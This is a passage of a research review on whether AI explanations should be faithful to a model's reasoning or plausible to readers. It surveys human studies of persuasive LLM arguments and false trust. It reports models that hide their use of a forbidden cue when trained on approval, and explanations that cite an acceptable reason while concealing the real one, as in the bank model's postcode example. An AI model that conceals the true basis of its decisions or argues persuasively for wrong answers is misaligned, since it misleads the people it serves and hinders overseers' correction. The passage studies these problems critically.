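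Another reason approval might help on medical questions and hurt on Math Book is that the two tasks give models different reasons to disclose. A symptom is an acceptable reason for a diagnosis, so raters have no cause to mark down an explanation that mentions it. On Math Book, however, a model gains by hiding its use of a forbidden solution. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that pursuing plausibility reduces faithfulness in general, but the evidence for this is strongest where giving the true reason would lower the score. These experiments did not test how approval affects people's ability to predict a model from its explanations, an issue Chen and colleagues raised in 2023.

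A more direct test would train two copies of one base model on human approval, one with a prompt that forbids using the cue and one with a prompt that allows it. If acknowledgment of the cue fell only in the first copy, the rule against using the cue would be responsible. If acknowledgment fell in both, raters' general preference for tidy, confident explanations would be a more likely cause.

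## What convincing explanations do to readers

Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can lead people to accept more wrong answers. How far this counts against plausibility depends on whether a convincing explanation changes the reader's belief in the answer, understanding of the model, or quality of decisions. Researchers often merge these outcomes, but a reader can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a doctor who reads an explanation of a correct diagnosis may accept the diagnosis and treat the patient well, but be wrong about why the model gave it. She may then trust the model with another patient when she shouldn't.

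### Believing the answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured belief. They took 100 commonsense questions from two datasets, with the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each of the 200 answers and an argument against it. People rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, giving 3,000 ratings, and 17 language models supplied another 13,600. The table shows the average change from ratings made without any argument:

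| Raters and dataset | For: right answer | For: wrong answer | Against: right answer | Against: wrong answer | Both: right answer | Both: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social-IQA | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | +0.45 | −1.08 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI models, Social-IQA | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 | −0.60 | +0.16 |
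| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Other models, Social-IQA | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 | −0.32 | +0.22 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 | −0.36 | +0.30 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised people's ratings by almost half a point, and an argument against a correct answer lowered them by more than a point. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom", and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many people share one. Sharing a bedroom would matter if the person in the question did so, but the argument gives no evidence of that.

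Arguments for right answers unexpectedly lowered people's ratings of those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. Another possible reason is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, whose raters may have been more generous. That would not affect comparisons between the new conditions, where the arguments still had a clear effect. Wrong answers on Social-IQA received average ratings of 2.81 with a supporting argument and 1.85 with an opposing one.

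If the earlier ratings are comparable, every kind of argument also made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without arguments, people rated right answers about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on Social-IQA and 1.9 points higher on CommonsenseQA. With both arguments, those gaps shrank to about 1.0 and 1.5.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues tested only explanations for wrong answers. They picked the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions and told language models to convince readers that it was definitely correct. Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

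All three increases were statistically significant, but they don't show that GPT-4 is the most persuasive. If the workers were judging the same answers, their ratings before the explanation should be similar for all three models. Those ratings differ by up to 0.78, more than any of the three increases.

The workers gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, even though each one defended a wrong answer. An explanation can support a wrong answer with true statements if it leaves out the evidence against that answer. An automated check found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations. It also found that 90% played up the answer's advantages over the alternatives, but the prompt had asked why the other options were wrong. Ajwani and colleagues did not count how often explanations of correct answers use the same techniques.

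*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared people's trust in right and wrong answers. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam questions with an answer and a short explanation by a Llama model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and indicated what it was based on.

In the headline result, average trust was nearly identical for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59). Those averages include only ratings that participants attributed to the explanation, about 65% of the total. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 higher. When participants relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Someone who spots a mistake in an explanation may well attribute their rating to their own knowledge, so the headline comparison probably leaves out many of the cases where people noticed an error.

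People were most vulnerable to wrong answers when they couldn't easily check them. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). The two styles that earned wrong answers the most trust both combined a neutral tone with citations or statistics. Every answer came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added.

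*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites all three of these studies in arguing that plausibility can mask a lack of faithfulness. But the researchers in those studies chose the answers and told a model to argue for them, so the model had made no decision to explain. The studies tested whether people believe wrong answers, not whether they notice unfaithful explanations.

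The results still suggest that people are unlikely to catch a false account of a model's computation just by reading it. A fluent argument can shift their judgement even about bedrooms and radios, which they know well, and they know almost nothing about a model's computation. More faithful explanations would probably lead people to reject more wrong answers only when the true reason discredits the answer, as when an explanation from Hase and Potts's model revealed that it had followed a note it had judged incorrect.

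### Deciding when to rely on the model

More belief is an improvement if the answer is right, so a study of decisions has to include both right and wrong answers and count the reader's mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants were high school graduates, who could follow the explanations but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each condition:

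| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. With arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw only the answer did worst overall. These results don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100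 judgments, though, so chance could easily explain a difference of seven points.

Two-sided arguments seemed to help Palod and colleagues' participants, but in Palta and colleagues' study they brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. The readers' starting knowledge may explain the difference. Palta and colleagues' raters could already tell most right answers from wrong ones, so the arguments mainly gave them reasons to doubt good judgments. Palod and colleagues' participants were close to guessing when they saw only the answer, so they had more room to improve.

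Other explanations that helped people catch errors also gave them something to check or a reason to doubt the answer. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In the prover-verifier game, people became better at judging solutions that a model had learned to make checkable.

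An explanation can also improve decisions without helping anyone spot an error, if the model is much better at the task than its users. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people were right 63% of the time on their own and the model 75%. Explanations of individual predictions improved neither people's final accuracy nor their sense of when to trust the model. The researchers contrast this with a study by Lai and Tan, in which the model was far better than people. In that study, explanations increased trust whether the model was right or wrong, and decisions improved because it was usually right.

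In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how trustworthy something was, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. Part of the accuracy gain may have come from volunteers copying the model's answers, if the explanations gave them away.

### Understanding the model

None of those results show whether readers understood how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues did ask participants whether each explanation had helped them understand this. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning traces, even though DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces while working out its answers and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

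A feeling of understanding is a poor measure of actual understanding. Hong and Roth earlier found that explanations made people more confident in predicting a model's behavior, but barely more accurate. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took two models' reasoning on easy math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether a later sentence changed when the model wrote it again. Then 80 people saw four earlier sentences and tried to pick the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

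In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The later sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," changed when the researchers removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader might expect it to depend instead on the sentence that restates the problem.

This shows that people can't tell which sentences shape the wording of later ones, but they may still understand the calculation. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started its next sentence differently, but it could still have done the same multiplication. The test did not measure effects on the final answer. The result is good evidence against reading a chain of thought as a literal record of which steps caused which, and weaker evidence that readers misunderstand the model's overall method.

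### Varying faithfulness and plausibility separately

To find out whether readers respond to faithfulness itself, researchers have to vary it while keeping plausibility the same. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, came close to this with written explanations when they asked 99 people to judge news headlines that a language model had suggested, some with deliberately false justifications. When people rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between types. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false justifications lower. But a deliberately false justification may also sound less sensible, so people may have been reacting to plausibility. The researchers also assumed that the model's ordinary justifications were faithful.

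Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, also don't separate the effects of faithfulness and plausibility. They showed people a classifier's verdicts on whether tweets were offensive, and highlighted the words that had decided the verdict, random words or no words. With a classifier that was 76% accurate, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. Random highlights are both unfaithful and implausible, so either flaw could have caused the drop.

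The same study also suggests that faithful explanations can increase overreliance. When a 97% accurate classifier made a mistake, people who had initially judged correctly switched to its answer 36% of the time if they saw faithful highlights, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. Each person faced only about one such case, and the researchers describe this measure as ambiguous.

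Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied plausibility and faithfulness separately. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students chest X-rays with highlights on either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant one. Each X-ray came with a very high or very low score for how faithfully the highlights represented the model. Participants, who knew that every model was 97% accurate, rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

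When the faithfulness score was high, doctors rated the model 1.81 points higher if the highlights were in the right place. Ratings could not exceed 2, so the average for faithful explanations with misplaced highlights was at most 0.19, or about neutral. Because the doctors were judging the model, their lower ratings do not necessarily show a bias against odd explanations. If a faithful explanation shows that a model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, a doctor has a good reason to reject the model.

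More worryingly, when a low faithfulness score indicated that the highlights misrepresented the model, doctors still rated it 1.11 points higher if the highlights were well placed. An explanation that doesn't describe the model should not have reassured them. Han and colleagues conclude that people without expertise rely on faithfulness instead, but the evidence is weak. On the X-rays, a high score raised the students' ratings by only 0.32 points with well-placed highlights and 0.09 with badly placed ones, and neither difference was significant.

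Nobody appears to have run this experiment with explanations written by a language model. Chat users don't see a faithfulness score, so if two written explanations are equally plausible, a difference in faithfulness could show up only later, when the reader uses the explanation to predict the model's other answers or to decide when to rely on the model.

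## Is plausibility a hazard or a second goal?

Doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment preferred models with well-placed highlights, even when they saw a low score indicating that the highlights misrepresented the model. Researchers disagree about how developers should respond to preferences like this. Some think pursuing plausible explanations is dangerous, while others think explanations are useless without plausibility. A more recent proposal is to judge explanations by whether people can act on them.

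Two invented cases help compare these positions. In one, a student asks a language model for the value of 5!, and the model writes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, although it had memorized the answer. In the other, a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but explains that her credit history is short. With a different postcode, she would have got the loan. Both explanations are plausible and neither describes what the model did, but only the bank model's explanation seems objectionable.

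### Understanding a decision and being persuaded of it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, start from research on why people explain things to each other, which is to learn, to check or correct someone's understanding, to assign blame, and to justify a decision. Justification serves the person explaining. Someone who reads a model's explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it, even if it is correct. Rewarding the model for plausibility therefore gives it a different goal from the reader's. They compare the difference this makes when the model is wrong to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

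Their example is a system in which a selector picks words from a film review and a predictor labels the review from those words alone. The developers have trained the selector to pick the words that people would pick. A reviewer writes that they were disappointed by how short an interesting movie about the history of Iran was. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and changing the word to "Hawaii" would reverse the label. But people avoid giving a country as a reason, so the selector passes on "disappointed", and the predictor labels the review negative. This highlight is faithful by the usual standard because it is all the predictor saw, but it hides the word that decided the label.

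The loan refusal works the same way, with the postcode in place of "Iran" and the credit history in place of "disappointed". If the bank rewards its model for giving acceptable reasons, it rewards this substitution. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, cites the view that it is unethical to optimize an explanation to hide undesirable attributes. The applicant also loses her best chance of disputing the decision, because she will collect evidence about her credit history rather than the use of her postcode.

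Jacovi and Goldberg don't think faithfulness is enough either. A selector could signal its decision through the position of the highlighted words, for example by highlighting the start of a review when it is positive. They trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlights, without the words. For one system, this classifier predicted the labels of film reviews correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in the training prevented the predictor from using the pattern, though this result doesn't prove that it did. They therefore want explanations to be faithful and to work the way readers assume they do.

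Their solution is to let the model decide from the full input, then pick words from it that produce the same decision on their own. This can't lower accuracy, because the decision comes first. But it would not reliably expose the postcode. Suppose the applicant also has a steady job, which would outweigh her short credit history if she lived elsewhere. The credit history alone might still produce a refusal, so the model could cite it and omit the postcode, even though the postcode made the difference.

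The argument about persuasion is much weaker for the tutor, because the student wants to understand factorials, not the model. A clear solution helps her do that, and a persuasive one would harm her only if it were wrong.

### A prediction about faithfulness

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that greater plausibility reduces faithfulness because they think developers effectively optimize chat models for plausibility. The models learn to sound human from human text, and training on human feedback then rewards responses that seem coherent to a rater.

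They offered this as a prediction, writing that the trend toward plausibility "may come at the cost" of faithfulness and that the objectives of human-feedback training "could potentially be at odds" with it. They ran no training experiment, and their examples show only that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Later evidence is mixed. Ferreira and colleagues found that training on a reward model's preferences could make a model rely more on stereotypes without making it acknowledge that reliance more, while Admoni and colleagues found that plausibility ratings barely changed when they trained for consistency with attribution scores.

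Agarwal and colleagues also want plausible explanations in education and storytelling, but faithful ones in medicine, finance and law. They gave the 5! example, and they say that an account of how the model computes factorials would not help a student learn. In their medical example, a model predicts epilepsy and cites blood counts and hormone levels, but relies on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor who knew this would reject the prediction.

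This division works for the tutor and the bank, but the industry is only a rough guide. A bank's chatbot that explains compound interest is in the same position as the tutor, while a tutoring program that marks an essay should give the student the real reason for the mark. A better guide is whether the reader wants to know about the subject or about the model's decision.

One remedy they suggest, fine-tuning models on curated explanations that follow correct reasoning, could make the problem worse, because the model may not have used that reasoning to reach its decision. A model trained this way could learn to cite sound financial reasons for every loan refusal, including those caused by the applicant's postcode.

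### When an honest explanation looks wrong

Plausibility scores can also penalize faithful explanations. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that how a model actually decides may make no sense to people. A faithful explanation of such a model will look wrong, so it will get a low score on a measure based on human expectations. An explanation that correctly cited the bank model's use of the postcode would probably score worse than the false one about credit history.

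To demonstrate this, Wang and Wang used a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which they could calculate each pixel's contribution exactly. They raised the weight of the top-left corner pixel until it contributed more than any other. The score on the Pointing Game, a plausibility test that checks whether the most important pixel lies within the digit, fell from 100% to 0%. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, and the explanations were still exact.

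This proves that the score can collapse while faithfulness stays perfect, but it isn't a good example of bad reasoning. The corner pixel raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so it didn't affect whether the classifier chose a 7 or a 1. A reader who asked why the classifier chose 7 would be right to consider the corner irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations should answer this kind of question, about why a model chose one option instead of another.

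A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to real bad reasoning. Wang and Wang made changes to photographs, too small for people to see, that led untrained networks to classify them correctly. One network went from 0.1% accuracy to almost 100%. A method that highlights important areas of an image picked out the objects much less precisely for this network than for a trained one. These highlights may have been accurate, since the untrained network had not learned anything about objects, but the method would seem to have failed if judged by plausibility.

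The uncertainty in that last case is a general problem. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that people can't tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), another survey, makes the same point. If an explanation of the loan refusal mentioned the postcode, the model might have wrongly used it, or the explanation might be false. The bank would have to change the postcode and run the application again to find out.

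Dembinsky and colleagues treat faithfulness as fundamental, but they also include plausibility among seven qualities that an explanation should have. Their review shows how easily researchers can confuse the two. The largest group of metrics, with 119 references, compares explanations with known answers in annotated or synthetic datasets. They count these metrics as measures of both faithfulness and plausibility. When the known answers come from human annotators, a higher score could mean that explanations became more faithful or only more human-like.

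*Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) also criticizes plausibility as a criterion for explanations. The title of a later version calls that criterion "surprisingly problematic".

### Why faithful explanations may still need to be plausible

The basic argument for treating plausibility as a second goal is that people learn nothing from an explanation they can't follow. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that a useful explanation must be faithful and intelligible, and that to be intelligible it must be plausible, meaning it agrees with human intuition. They work on educational software, and give the example of a model that judges a student to be disengaged because she did well on a problem, an explanation they call nonsensical.

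But a teacher would reject that explanation because she understood it. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, and it could hardly serve as evidence if nobody could understand it. Understanding an explanation seems to require that it be readable, and perhaps that the reader have some background knowledge, but not that it match the reader's intuitions. For example, "We refused the loan because of your postcode" is as easy to understand as "We refused the loan because of your credit history".

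Pinto and Paquette's study design supports this distinction. Participants try to predict whether a model will flag a student for gaming a tutoring program, or exploiting the software to get answers without learning. The explanation is a set of patterns in features labelled v01 to v24. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that participants could succeed by matching patterns without understanding the model's purpose. An explanation could therefore help people predict a model even if they had no idea whether its reasons made sense.

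In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) draw on the organizational theorist Karl Weick's account of how people make sense of surprising events. In Weick's account, people can't take in all the available information, and when they have to act they can't yet tell whether their understanding is accurate, so they settle for a story that is good enough to act on. Kaur and colleagues infer that people who have a plausible explanation of a model's output won't look for the accurate one.

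If readers need a coherent story, that supports treating plausibility as both a goal and a hazard. An explanation without such a story leaves readers to invent their own, but a coherent story also stops them from checking. That hazard would fit with Palta and colleagues' finding that arguments for wrong answers made those answers seem more likely.

Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist using a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A map of the areas most important to the model's prediction highlights the lungs, but also highlights marks near the edge of the image that have nothing to do with the disease. The radiologist could take this as a warning, or could suppose that the patient had coughed and moved, and so dismiss a flaw that the explanation had revealed. Making explanations more faithful would not solve this problem by itself. Kaur and colleagues did not test how often radiologists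 would reason like this.

Their remedies mostly change what people see alongside the explanation. A system could ask the radiologist for an opinion before showing the map, display similar patients with different diagnoses, or point out cases in which the model is uncertain. At the bank, a loan officer who reads about a short credit history has little reason to investigate, but she would have one if the system also showed her a nearly identical applicant from another postcode who got the loan.

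Resck and colleagues argue, in reply to Jacovi and Goldberg, that their method changes only the classifier, so the explainer is never trained to convince anyone. They also cite Zhou and colleagues for the view that, when two explainers are equally correct, the one whose explanations agree better with people's may be preferable.

The argument about persuasion doesn't apply to training that changes what the model relies on. If the bank trained its model to use income and repayment history instead of the postcode, a sensible explanation could also be true. This would be the best outcome for the loan applicant, because an honest explanation alone would leave her with an unfair refusal. But the defence works only if the training removes the postcode's influence. The model might learn to use her school or local branch as a substitute, and the bank would need a faithful explanation to notice.

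### Evidence that the two can go together

*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) compares six attribution methods on small text classifiers. Lu and Ma used GPT-4 in place of a human expert to rank the words in each text by importance, and they measured plausibility by agreement with its ranking. LIME and a method based on Shapley values did best overall on faithfulness, and both also shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on two datasets. Lu and Ma conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can be complementary.

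The 60% figure only weakly supports this. The texts in those two datasets averaged only seven to nine words, so two random rankings would share about half of their top four. Agreement over the full rankings was also weak.

The words GPT-4 itself picked are better evidence for their conclusion. On a dataset of news topics, deleting those words reduced one classifier's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.44 or less for words picked by the four methods based on attention or gradients. GPT-4 had no access to the classifier's internal workings, so the classifier must often have relied on words that seem sensible.

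Even so, Lu and Ma did not train anything for faithfulness or plausibility. They show that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible when the model has sensible reasons, as when it identifies the topic of a news article. The loan case is difficult because people wouldn't accept the model's real reason.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes a compromise for explanations that people will act on. An explanation may leave out algorithmic detail to be more practical, but what remains must be correct. It also has to be faithful to whatever it is about. A worked solution is about arithmetic, so it meets this standard if the arithmetic is right. The bank's explanation is about a decision, so it could leave out dozens of minor factors but not the postcode.

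### What researchers mean by plausibility

Much of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "plausibility". *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which presents a scheme for grading explanations, compares two definitions. Agarwal and colleagues base theirs on coherence. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's, an explanation that convinces people of a wrong prediction is still plausible, so deception is a built-in risk only under their definition.

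Other papers define plausibility differently. Wood-Doughty and colleagues call an explanation plausible if a person can reason about it, and add that what is plausible to an expert may not be plausible to a layperson. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. Under that definition, a reader who already suspected the bank of using postcodes would find the honest explanation more plausible than the false one.

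Most of the arguments concern one of three qualities, which have different effects in the two cases:

| Meaning of plausible | Tutor's worked solution | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The student can follow each step. | The applicant can follow the true reason as easily as the false one. |
| Matches human reasons | The student sees the method a teacher would use. | The model is better off citing credit history than the postcode. |
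| Persuasive | The student accepts the answer, which is good only if it is right. | The applicant is less likely to challenge the decision. |

Jacovi and Goldberg object to persuasion, while Wang and Wang object to scoring explanations by how well they match human expectations. Neither objection counts against readability. Pinto and Paquette have a good argument for readability, but they use it to defend agreement with intuition, which is a different quality.

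Resck and colleagues treat two of the meanings as nearly interchangeable. They thought that asking people to rate their explanations would only repeat the work of the annotators who had marked the important words, so they did not collect ratings. But those annotators were justifying a label, not judging whether an explanation convinced them. Different words might convince a reader, and so might an explanation of a wrong label.

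The disagreement is about whether to train models to match human reasons. Such training seems defensible when it changes how the model decides, as Resck and colleagues intend, and dangerous when it changes only the explanation.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a different standard called actionability. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. One reason to care about this, according to *Position*, is that explanations rarely influence real-world work. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest comparing people's accuracy, speed and harmful mistakes with and without explanations.

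They regard faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient. People can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but a faithful one may be too technical to help them. At the same time, they argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations written by language models, for three reasons:

- **Randomness.** A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an answer that changes after an edit may have changed by chance.
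- **Sensitivity to wording.** Removing a comma can change an answer, so an edit may have an effect that has nothing to do with its meaning.
- **Unreliable edits.** A model may still predict a sentiment after researchers have deleted every emotional word, because it falls back on general knowledge. Unnatural text can cause it to refuse, and artificial text may contain patterns that help it pass the test.

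These objections create a problem for their own position, because if faithfulness can't be measured well, nobody can tell whether an explanation is safe to act on. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that researchers account for each source of error, but they ran no experiments and don't explain how a developer could establish faithfulness in practice.

Repeated trials and a control can deal with much of the error, so the problem is less serious than it looks. Suppose the bank runs one application 50 times with each of two postcodes, and the model approves it 15 times with one and 40 times with the other. The approval rates differ by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17. As a control, the bank changes only the punctuation, and the approval rate moves by 4 points. The postcode clearly affects the decision, so an explanation that doesn't mention it omits a major cause.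 Swapping one real postcode for another also keeps the application ordinary, which avoids most of the problems with unnatural text.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also concede that a failed edit can be informative. If a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, this may be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

Tests like these are better at exposing an unfaithful explanation than at proving that one is faithful. If swapping the postcode had no effect, the model might still be using the applicant's school to infer where she lives. But the bank can still apply the condition without a complete measure of faithfulness, by listing the influences that would make a refusal unacceptable, testing for each of them, and rejecting explanations that omit one that affected the decision.

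Not every action requires a faithful explanation, either. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The evidence would need to be true and relevant, but how the model found it wouldn't matter. In Palod and colleagues' exam study, a different model wrote the arguments for and against each answer, and those arguments may still have helped people judge the answer.

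The student is in the same position as that doctor, because she can check each step of the multiplication herself. The loan applicant can't check the bank's explanation, and whether she should dispute the refusal depends on why the model turned her down. She needs a faithful explanation, and so does anyone at the bank who has to correct the model.

Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. But simulatability is close to what the applicant needs, since she wants to know which changes would lead to a different decision.

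Testing whether people act on an explanation would not be enough to protect her. If she is told "Your credit history is short," she could spend two years building up her credit, apply again from the same address, and be refused again. Researchers who recorded only whether she understood the explanation and took a reasonable step would count it as a success. To find the fault, they would have to follow her through the second application, just as they would have to ask the student to work out 6! on her own to test the tutor fairly.
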